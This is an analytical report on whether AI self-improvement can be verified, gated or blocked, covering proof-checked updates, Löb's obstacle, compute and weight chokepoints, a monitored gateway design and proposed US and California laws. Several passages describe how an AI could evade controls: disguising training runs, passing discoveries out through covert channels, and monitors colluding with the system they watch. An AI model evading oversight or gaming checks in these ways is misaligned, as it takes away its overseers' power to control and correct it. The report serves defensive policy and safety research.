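The paper also concludes that no algorithm can make this prediction even for programs already certified as safe, which is the case that matters most in practice. This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. In one of the paper's examples, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change leaves it unable to answer any input except 0. The change makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them.

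The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 when given 0, and the new version, when given 0, first runs the old version on input 1 and then returns 0. A safe program then stays safe only if its old version finishes on input 1, and no algorithm can decide that in every case. The kind of change therefore determines whether anyone can predict its effect. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting a system to a small set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this also rules out some self-improvement.

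The new version exists as a file before anyone runs it, so a laboratory can also pause the system and check that file instead of predicting the new version from the old one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this is possible in principle for a single finite system but warns that it may take impossibly long. Chess is also finite, but its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions are too many for anyone to search.

The paper also argues that a supervisor weaker than the AI can observe only part of its behaviour, so it could miss a harmful change in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this problem would be just as hard to verify as the AI. But a proof can cover behaviour that nobody has observed. For example, anyone can prove that a program that doubles whole numbers always returns an even number, without running the program. The proof concerns the program's text, so Schneider's limit on monitors that watch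 single runs doesn't apply. A simple program can check such a proof, even if a much more capable system found it.

### A checker that accepts only what it can prove

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic gates that accept or reject proposed updates to an AI system. A gate is *sound* if every update it accepts is a real improvement, and *complete* if it accepts every real improvement. The paper proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can be both. For any such gate, there is an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding random choices to the gate doesn't help, and hiding the gate's code only makes such an update harder to find.

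A gate can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. A more useful sound design is *proof-carrying code*, in which whoever proposes the code also supplies a proof that it obeys a stated rule. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones.

For example, suppose an AI instance proposes new code for reading a table, and the code may read only positions 0 to 10. The code takes a whole number *x* between 0 and 10, sets *y* = 10 − *x*, and reads position *x* + *y*. This is always position 10, so the code is safe. But a simple checker that tracks only the range of each number rejects the code. It calculates that *x* and *y* can each be anything from 0 to 10, so *x* + *y* could be as high as 20.

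The instance then attaches a one-line proof:

*x* + *y* = *x* + (10 − *x*) = 10.

A checker that can verify simple algebra now accepts the code. If the code read position *x* + *y* + 1 instead, it would always read position 11, so no valid proof of safety would exist. The checker would reject the code however persuasively the instance argued for it.

Linux has a similar problem. Users can load small programs into its kernel, but only after a verifier has checked them. Sun (2025) reports in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* that the verifier sometimes rejects safe programs because it tracks the range of each value but not how the values are related. Sun proposes that software outside the kernel do the difficult reasoning and return a proof, which the kernel would then check. In a conference abstract, Sun describes this check as linear-time, so a proof twice as long takes about twice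 as long to check.

### How many improvements would it reject?

Some changes are safe even though no one can prove it. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample and overwrites the model's weights if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program never touches the weights, but a strict checker must reject it until someone proves the conjecture.

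Moser and colleagues show that, under their simple definition of improvement, any proof-based gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list every update that has a valid proof, but no computer can list every real improvement. If the first list lacked only finitely many improvements, adding them would give a computer the complete list, which is impossible.

The theorem doesn't establish how many of the missed improvements a laboratory would care about. Suppose a laboratory considers 150 safe changes in a year, each of which would improve its system by 1 per cent. If the gains multiply, all 150 changes together would make the system about 4.4 times as good (1.01¹⁵⁰). If the laboratory can prove only 50 of them safe and makes only those, the system becomes about 1.6 times as good.

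The loss would probably be much greater for training than for ordinary code. A new weights file contains billions of numbers that people can't read the way they read a program, so a strict checker might reject almost every newly trained model. That would be a serious problem for a laboratory that wants better models, but it is the result someone would want if they were using the checker to stop self-improvement.

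### Approving a more capable successor

In these examples, a simple checker outside the AI system decides whether to accept a change. If the system itself has to approve its successor, it must establish that the successor's actions will be acceptable without knowing what they will be. If it could predict everything the successor would do, it could do the same things itself and would gain little from building it.

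Researchers call this *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on it by the institute's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

An AI system could build a successor that acts only after proving that its action is safe, but the present system would then have to prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle to doing so.

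1. The present system approves only what it can prove from a fixed set of axioms.
2. The successor uses the same axioms and acts only after proving that the action is safe.
3. To approve the successor in advance, the present system must prove, for actions it hasn't examined, that if the axioms prove an action safe, then it is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about an action only if it can also prove directly that the action is safe.
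5. The successor can therefore take only actions that the present system could have proved safe itself, which defeats much of the purpose of building a more capable one.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the theorem in symbols. Let Σ be the axioms, let ⊢ mean "proves", and let Prov(*X*) mean that Σ proves *X*. Then

if Σ ⊢ (Prov(*X*) → *X*), then Σ ⊢ *X*.

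The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose Σ proves that if *X* is provable from Σ, then *X* is true. Add to Σ the assumption that *X* is false. The enlarged set proves that Σ doesn't prove *X*, which is the same as proving that the enlarged set is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged set is therefore inconsistent. Since assuming that *X* is false leads to a contradiction, Σ proves *X*.

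*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on a sequence of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next will serve the same goal. The two researchers ran into a difficulty known as the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent can justify trusting its successor's axioms if they are weaker than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

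Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions that keep an endless line of agents above a set level of reasoning power, but calls them somewhat artificial. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two systems of logic designed to avoid the obstacle. A system could also rely on estimates that it can revise later, rather than on proofs. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), the obstacle doesn't seem to apply to such estimates.

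A laboratory can largely avoid the Löbian obstacle by using the same outside checker for every generation. The checker examines a separate proof for each change, so nobody has to prove that the successor reasons well in general. People still have to accept the checker's axioms without proof, as mathematicians accept theirs. The obstacle returns if the laboratory lets the AI system approve a new checker, so the system has to be kept from replacing it.

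### Is a list of safe changes any easier?

A laboratory might try to avoid most of this by permitting only changes that seem harmless, such as software updates and extra memory. In *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019), Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher then at DeepMind, argues that this is much harder than it looks, because to prevent even one kind of modification, people would need to understand self-improvement so deeply that they could probably solve the whole problem of making it safe.

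Kumar's argument is persuasive for rules about the effects of a change. A faster way of loading data is an ordinary software update, but it also lets a laboratory run more experiments each day. To forbid every change that speeds up AI research, people would need to know in advance which changes will do so.

The argument is much weaker for rules about which files may change. A laboratory can forbid new weights files without any theory of what makes a model better. Kumar objects to simple prohibitions for a different reason. They solve the problem by forbidding self-improvement, and he wants people to be able to build systems that safely create successors too capable for people to assess directly. Someone who wants to block self-improvement doesn't share that objection.

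Creighton (2019) reports in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* that Kumar's team also tried to work around the Löbian obstacle in a simulated world. Their method required a proof that an action was safe for an unspecified number of future steps. The team tried to prove a theorem about several rounds of this, which Kumar called a massive undertaking. They built much of the groundwork and learned more about what a full proof would require.

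### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems now write long proofs that software can check line by line. This makes a strict checker more practical, because the instance that proposes a change can also write the proof. The laboratory doesn't have to trust that instance, since a correct checker will reject any proof with a gap. As proofs become easier to produce, the laboratory will have to reject fewer safe changes because nobody had time to prove them safe.

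Much progress is possible on individual cases of an undecidable problem, as with the busy beaver problem. One version asks for the most steps a simple computing machine with a given number of states can take before it stops. No algorithm can answer this for every number of states. Alfonseca and colleagues used a version of the problem to illustrate how hard containment would be, and noted that about 40 machines with only five states were still unresolved.

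An online collaboration has since settled the five-state case. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues report a computer-checked proof that the answer is 47,176,870 steps. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, and no single method worked for all of them. Thirteen needed individual proofs, one of which is almost 7,000 lines long.

Blanchard and colleagues point out, however, that the standard axioms of set theory can't settle the problem for 748 states. AI-written proofs can't remove limits like this, but a useful change to an AI system may well have a proof even if some other program of the same size doesn't.

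### What exactly should the proof establish?

Even a flawless proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Some statements about an AI system are easy to write exactly but leave a lot out.

| Statement to prove | Can people state it exactly? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The weights file is the same as before | Yes | Successors, notes and changes to the scaffold |
| The new code reads only permitted files | Yes | What the code does with their contents |
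| The new code gives the same results as the old code, but faster | Yes | What the laboratory does with the extra speed |
| A judge program approves every output | Yes, once someone has written the judge | Anything the judge gets wrong |
| The successor will never harm anyone | Not at present | What counts as harm, and how the world will respond |

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) recommend building AI systems from parts already proved safe. One design runs a judge program on every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. As long as the model and the judge always finish running, every final output satisfies the judge. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

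It is easy to write a judge program that checks whether a number is between 0 and 1, but much harder to write one that recognises every piece of training data that would make a successor less honest.

Test scores are easy to state exactly, but they can be misleading. A gate that limits both the number of proposed updates and the time allowed for each test can find every improvement in the timed score, but Moser and colleagues show that the system can still lose abilities. Suppose a system can do ten tasks, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit, so its timed score is 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. The gate accepts every update because the timed score rises each time. After five updates the score is 5, but the system can do only five tasks instead of ten. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

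Pu and colleagues cite research in which the scores used to accept updates rose while an outside measure of correctness fell.

A safety checker may also let self-improvement continue. If an instance proves that its new training code gives identical results to the old code in half the time, almost any safety checker should accept it. The laboratory can then train successors faster, and they may find more such improvements. To stop this, the checker would need either a rule against making AI research more productive, which nobody knows how to state precisely, or a cruder rule that also rejects many harmless changes.

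## Can self-improvement be blocked at a few points instead of at every instance?

A laboratory may never be able to define exactly which changes make AI research more productive, but it doesn't have to if every important change requires something the laboratory controls. A *chokepoint* is a resource or step that self-improvement requires and that few parties control. If people can block self-improvement at chokepoints, they don't have to watch every instance of it, so step 5 of the monitoring argument is false.

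The number of instances is large and growing quickly. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute summarised in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the upper bound on agents that could soon exist worldwide at nearly 2 billion, if they run on cheap models. The number of chips is growing more slowly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents with 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity.

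### Four places to stand guard

Large training runs, stores of weights, computing clusters and decisions to put a successor to work are all much rarer than instances.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | What an evader would need | Would a covert channel help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing a large training run | The developer's leadership | Another run of similar size, or one disguised as experiments | It could arrange the disguise but not supply the computing |
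| Reading, copying or replacing the weights | The developer's security staff | Access rights, or a capable model from somewhere else | Hardly, because the files are too large |
| Giving jobs time on a cluster | The developer, and often a cloud company | Chips that neither of them controls | It could carry instructions to an outside cluster |
| Putting a successor to work | Senior staff, perhaps with outside approvers | A misleading safety report, or a way to run the model without approval | It could help instances agree on a misleading account |

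Stopping a training run takes one decision, however many instances are working on it, and a company can make that decision without reading the agents' messages. OpenAI has paused training on its most capable models twice since July 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by six weeks, to January.

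Anthropic has also asked the US Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones. This wait would guard the last chokepoint in the table. A finished weights file does nothing until somebody runs it, so a lab can keep a new model out of its research even after training it.

Weights need a different safeguard. Instances can use a model without being able to read its file, much as people use a search engine without getting a copy of its index. A laboratory can therefore keep the weights on a few machines that answer requests, and limit how much data leaves those machines.

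When a training job runs on a cluster, the company that owns the cluster could often intervene as well as the AI developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An instance that fooled its developer about a training job would still be running that job in another company's data center. The cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, but it may not know what they are calculating.

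### How large is a large training run?

The largest known training run as of July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second as in the earlier examples, would take almost five months to perform that many.

Newer models don't necessarily take more computation to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a statement from Anthropic that most of its frontier models use no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the later stages of training, and that many use considerably fewer. In a reply, Vladimir_Nesov points out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the very largest may have used more.

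A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a month on 100,000 of the example chips, or nine and a half months on 10,000. Ten thousand chips are a lot for an evader to acquire but a small part of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 equalled about 16 million H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick). OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, which together could finish the run in under two days. The five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total between them.

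The final training run is also a small part of what developers spend on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company and period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
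| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

Most of the rest was spent on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

A rule that covered only final training runs would therefore not cover most of the research, including the experiments used to find better ways to train models. It could also miss a disguised run, because a job on 10,000 chips would use only about 0.6 per cent of the computing in a fleet like OpenAI's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could already complete more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023. To prevent a disguised run, people would have to control the software that assigns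 chips to jobs and limit how many chips related jobs can use in total. Instances could use a covert channel to help split a run into harmless-looking parts, but every part would still need chips.

### Benthall's argument from 2015

The case for guarding hardware and data, rather than code, is older than today's language models. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used it to argue that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. The target was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes the growth of a system's intelligence *I* as

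d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*.

*O* is the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R*, which Bostrom calls *recalcitrance*, is how hard the system is to improve. When a system works on itself, *O* grows with its intelligence, *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that *R* might grow too, because a system would make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one.

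How *R* grows makes a large difference. Suppose intelligence starts at 1, effort always equals intelligence, and time is in years. If *R* stays at 1, intelligence reaches about 22,000 after ten years. If *R* grows in proportion to intelligence, it reaches only 11. If *R* grows as the square root of intelligence, it reaches 36.

To find out how *R* behaves, Benthall looked at prediction from data, an ability that most others depend on. In the standard Bayesian account, a system starts with expectations (its *prior*) and revises them as evidence comes in. It can get better at this in four ways.

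1. It can calculate more accurately, but not more accurately than perfectly.
2. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
3. It could start with a better prior. But the prior is by definition whatever the system has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
4. It can get better data, which has no fixed limit but requires contact with the outside world.

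A system can therefore improve itself only to a limited extent by rewriting its own code. Further improvement requires faster hardware and better data, both of which depend on the system's surroundings. Benthall concluded that people worried about AI should turn to policy on data access and storage.

A limit doesn't matter much if it is a long way off. Code that wastes 99 per cent of its chips' capacity can become 100 times faster before it reaches the hardware's limit. Benthall's analysis doesn't show how much room is left, and Anthropic's models have already sped up one small training program by a factor of about 52.

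An AI system can learn whether a training method works by training a model and testing it on the laboratory's own chips, whereas it would need patients to learn what a drug does. In this kind of AI research, the need for data that Benthall describes is therefore largely a need for more hardware. That strengthens the case for chokepoints, because whoever controls the chips also controls the experiments.

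### Could software do it alone?

Developers behave as if hardware matters. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used for frontier training runs has been growing four- or fivefold a year.

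But better methods have also made a large difference. Anthropic's statement includes models that advanced the frontier of capabilities in 2026 with at most a fifth of the operations that went into Grok 4 a year earlier. Stewart cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history, though cheaper and better chips explain part of that fall.

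Some researchers think that AI could set off a *software-only intelligence explosion*, in which it improves algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a reason to doubt this. Many new algorithms help only in large training runs. A hypothetical design, for example, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Some past software gains may therefore have depended on growth in computing power, and such gains would be smaller if that growth stopped.

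Davidson accepts that this counts against a software-only explosion but thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress. If they compare algorithms every few months, computing grows little between comparisons. At a fivefold increase per year, training runs grow by only about 50 per cent in three months, so little of the measured gain can come from the extra scale. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

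The term "compute governance" covers both freezing chip production and controlling which jobs a cluster runs. If software alone can sustain rapid improvement, a freeze on new chips would not stop it, because a laboratory could go on improving its systems with the chips it has. Control over the cluster's jobs could still stop it, since the experiments have to run somewhere.

### Ways round a chokepoint

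Better training methods weaken any control that applies only above a fixed number of operations. Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs about 3.7 × 10²⁴. A thousand chips could train it in three and a half months, and the rule would not apply. backslashN raised this concern about Anthropic's figures. Lowering the threshold every year would keep such models covered, but it would also bring in many more companies, universities and harmless projects, until the control no longer applied at only a few points.

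In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) urges companies to publish how much computing went into each model. Anyone setting a threshold would need those figures to know how fast to lower it.

Another way to avoid detection is to spread the work over many sites. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, so a developer that needs more computing than one cluster can supply in that time may use several at once. An evader might do the same with clusters that are each too small to attract attention.

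The limits on covert channels help the defender here, because sites that train one model together have to exchange updates repeatedly. For a model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each, a full update is 1.6 trillion bits. An ordinary connection of a billion bits per second carries that in 27 minutes, but a covert channel of 100 bits per second would need about 500 years. Compression and less frequent updates reduce the traffic, but not enough to fit it into such a channel. Secret training across several sites would therefore have to use ordinary connections and disguise its updates as ordinary traffic.

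Chips can also end up outside anyone's records. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That concentration helps with monitoring, but Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 100,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

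Research results are even harder to contain. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on experiments and other research computing, and a competitor who knows what worked can skip much of that. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's finding that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models on. A description of a better training method can be much shorter. If it fits in a 500-token note, a covert channel of 1 bit per second could carry it out of the laboratory in under two and a half hours.

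A covert channel would probably help an evader most by carrying a discovery from a closely guarded cluster, where the experiments were run, to an unguarded one with too little compute to run them. The channel can't carry the weights or the chips, so the unguarded cluster would still have to train the model.

AI systems can improve without training, through better scaffolds and persistent memory. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) points out that software firms of any size can use agent tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex to run loops that maintain and extend their own code. Its example is a logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight. The company doesn't run a cluster or store any weights.

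If the agent uses a model over the internet, the model's developer is still a chokepoint, because it can see the requests and cut the customer off. But the developer has to tell a dangerous loop from ordinary programming, and it has no such control over models that people can download. Epoch AI expects any ability that appears at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A control on scaffolds that relies on the developer may therefore last only months for each new level of ability.

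### A gateway with a human signature

In December 2026, James Ginns, Lydia Preston and Malcolm Murray of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a design that combines several chokepoints. They consider a moratorium the obvious response to recursive self-improvement but see no prospect of the international agreement it would need. They want a laboratory to be able to automate its research while people keep the power to stop it.

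The research system can act only through a single gateway, and people sort its expected actions by risk before each project. The gateway permits only operations that people have approved in advance, so the system can't propose one action and carry out another. The gateway also records what happened in a form that reveals tampering, and a copy goes outside the company.

Two AI monitors also check the work. One comes from the same developer as the research system and reads every action before it takes effect. Ginns and colleagues think that only a model of similar ability could keep up with the research system, but this monitor might share that system's blind spots or collude with it. A second monitor, from a different developer, therefore has to approve every non-routine action and also checks a sample of the routine ones.

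The second monitor reports to an independent panel outside the company, and the panel reports to a government body, bypassing the company's board. Any of the monitoring systems can freeze a run immediately. Only a person on the panel can end the freeze, so company staff can't overrule it when a deadline is close.

A person must also approve the creation of every successor and its promotion to new work. This limits the pace of self-improvement as well as its direction. If AI could produce a new generation every 10 days, there would be about 36 in a year. Adding 30 days of human review to each would reduce that to about nine. Someone who wanted to block self-improvement altogether could refuse every approval.

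Other work supports parts of this design. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from a formal model that a system can rewrite any safeguard within its reach, so the boundary must lie outside everything the system can edit. Pu and colleagues describe self-improving systems that already follow this principle on a small scale. One may not edit the programs that check and record its work. In another, someone other than the system being improved must control the criteria for success.

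虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese article from July, proposes four gates, covering an AI's powers to modify itself, its access to key resources, its evaluation and its deployment. The evaluation gate adds to the British design by dividing the stages of improvement among different systems, so that none can complete the improvement cycle alone.

The second monitor may add less protection than it seems to, because, as *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns, a different verifier is not necessarily an independent one. The arrangement also requires a company to let a competitor's model read its research. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the company would have to agree to this or be compelled by law.

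The freezes could become a burden too. With a million actions a day and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, as in the earlier example, the outside panel would face 10,000 decisions a day. To cut that to ten, the monitors would have to wrongly freeze no more than one action in 100,000, and they would then probably let more real violations through.

In the test, the design stopped three of the five hypothetical incidents before they took effect. Each incident was modelled on something AI systems had done in experiments.

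Three successes in five incidents is a modest result for a system with so many layers, although publishing it makes the proposal more credible. It doesn't establish a failure rate, because even if the incidents were a fair sample, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. The incidents were also hypothetical, so they tested the plan and not working software.

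The human signature is a chokepoint only if the signer can refuse for good reasons. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that AI review can replace human understanding. They endorse a 2024 call by an international group of scientists to keep AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless people explicitly agree and take part. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI's researchers each direct almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of 2026. A reviewer can't reconstruct all of that work before signing. But a reviewer who is unsure can refuse to sign, while someone watching 30,000 agents may not know there is anything to decide.

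### Which routes stay open?

Chokepoints work best against a successor trained at the frontier. This route requires many thousands of chips for weeks, permission to use them, and a decision to deploy the result. Hidden messages can't replace any of these. New hardware is at least as easy to control, because factories and shipments are hard to hide. Step 5 is wrong for these routes, because people could block them without following what each instance is doing, provided they controlled the experiments as well as the final training run.

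A laboratory can prevent unauthorised fine-tuning of its own model by guarding one set of weights, but anyone with a few chips can fine-tune a model that is free to download. The supply of chips limits how many helper agents can run. This limit is real inside a laboratory that rations its computing, but loose in the wider world, where the capacity to run agents more than quadruples in a year.

Notes and scaffolds remain the weak point. A laboratory can route them all through one gateway, but something there still has to judge their content. Outside a laboratory, there may be no gateway. Benthall argues that a system with fixed weights and fixed chips must eventually run out of improvements, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody has measured how far it could get first. If it would stall quickly, control over training would be enough to block recursive self-improvement, but if it could first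 invent much cheaper training methods, it could also undermine the chokepoints on training.

Each of these controls also works only if whoever holds it is willing to use it. Developers hold most of them now, and they are competing to build better successor systems.

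## Could a ban on self-improving AI be written and verified?

A law could require competing developers to use the controls they have, but it would have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from ordinary engineering with AI tools. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the AI-safety nonprofit FAR.AI to list the conditions under which it would make sense to pursue recursive self-improvement (RSI). One member dropped out because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others soon realised that they had to define RSI more clearly. One question was whether it includes cases where people still do some of the work but AI makes the whole process much faster, which Conitzer thinks is already happening. Another was whether it includes cases where AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve each step.

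### How much would a ban cover?

Much depends on the answers. By Anthropic's figures, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues add that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

| A rule against AI research in which | Share of Anthropic's research covered in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI collaborates or does more | Over 90 per cent |
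| AI leads and people supervise | About 26 per cent |
| AI works with no human involvement | None of the measured areas |

The broadest rule would stop nearly all of the company's present research, while the narrowest would stop none of it. The company could keep complying with the narrowest rule by having an employee approve each step without understanding it, which Bodkin and colleagues call meaningless approval. A law could require comprehension audits before an approval counts, but this would slow the research a great deal.

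They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people fear. A laboratory could obey a concrete rule such as "no model may edit its own weights" while its AI trained one successor after another.

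### The wording of the proposals

Bodkin and colleagues endorse a call by scientists from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under the statement, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". The word "able" means that a laboratory must build systems that can't improve themselves alone, even if they would never try. "Assistance" means that humans must help with the change as well as approve it. But "itself" could exclude successor systems, which are currently the main route to better AI. The statement has no legal force, and the quoted sentence doesn't specify who would check compliance.

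Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a law with criminal penalties that would ban AI models that recursively self-improve or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes the act from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Independent auditors in every frontier laboratory would report directly to the agency.

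The part about shutdown controls is fairly easy to apply, because a laboratory can list those controls and check whether they have changed. The part about self-improving models is harder to apply. When 1,000 instances each do a small research task and staff combine the results, the laboratory is improving its models, and a court would have to decide whether any one model had improved itself.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, largely avoids that question. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit the "rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to development, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) concludes that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models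 before any internal or external use.

Limits on inputs are easier to obey than limits on capabilities, since developers often don't know how capable a model will be until they have trained it. The act also leaves CAISI, rather than Congress, with the hard decision of what counts as "meaningful" oversight. One advantage is that an agency can revise its definition faster than a legislature can amend a law.

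Three members of Congress, including the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the act on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing quickly.

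Jackson, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations of the research system call for stronger safeguards. Automation comes in degrees, so thresholds for stronger safeguards suit the problem better than a single line between legal and illegal, but they have no force until a legislature or a company adopts them.

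Another option is to ban superintelligent AI itself rather than the self-improvement that might produce it. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. According to MeriTalk, his bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that a new cabinet-level department would police the industry. Such a ban would still need a definition of superintelligence. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that many people want a crisp definition, but he doesn't think there is a standard one. A ban on superintelligence would also leave a laboratory free to automate its research right up to the prohibited level, and the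 laboratory may not know where that level is.

The most modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have NIST, the US standards agency, track AI self-improvement. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

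### Counting computing and days

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes SB 11, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Two others have drawn more analysis. AB 1 would place evaluators inside companies and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit two things that people can count.

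SB 27 would place two limits on frontier AI developers. The first would limit the share of a company's computing that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would bar a developer from using a frontier model to automate AI research for a set period after the model's weights last changed, though the developer could still train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. Both limits would begin in April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in 12 months and trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

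Regulators could apply either limit without deciding whether a model is improving "itself". But a cap on the share of computing power used for research would let that research grow with the company's fleet. Suppose the cap is 50 per cent and a company has computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, as OpenAI did at the end of 2025. It could use the equivalent of 850,000 H100s for research, and twice that if its fleet doubled. To hold research computing steady, the state would then have to cut the cap to 25 per cent. Under the bill, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and companies would need independent verification of their monthly safety reports.

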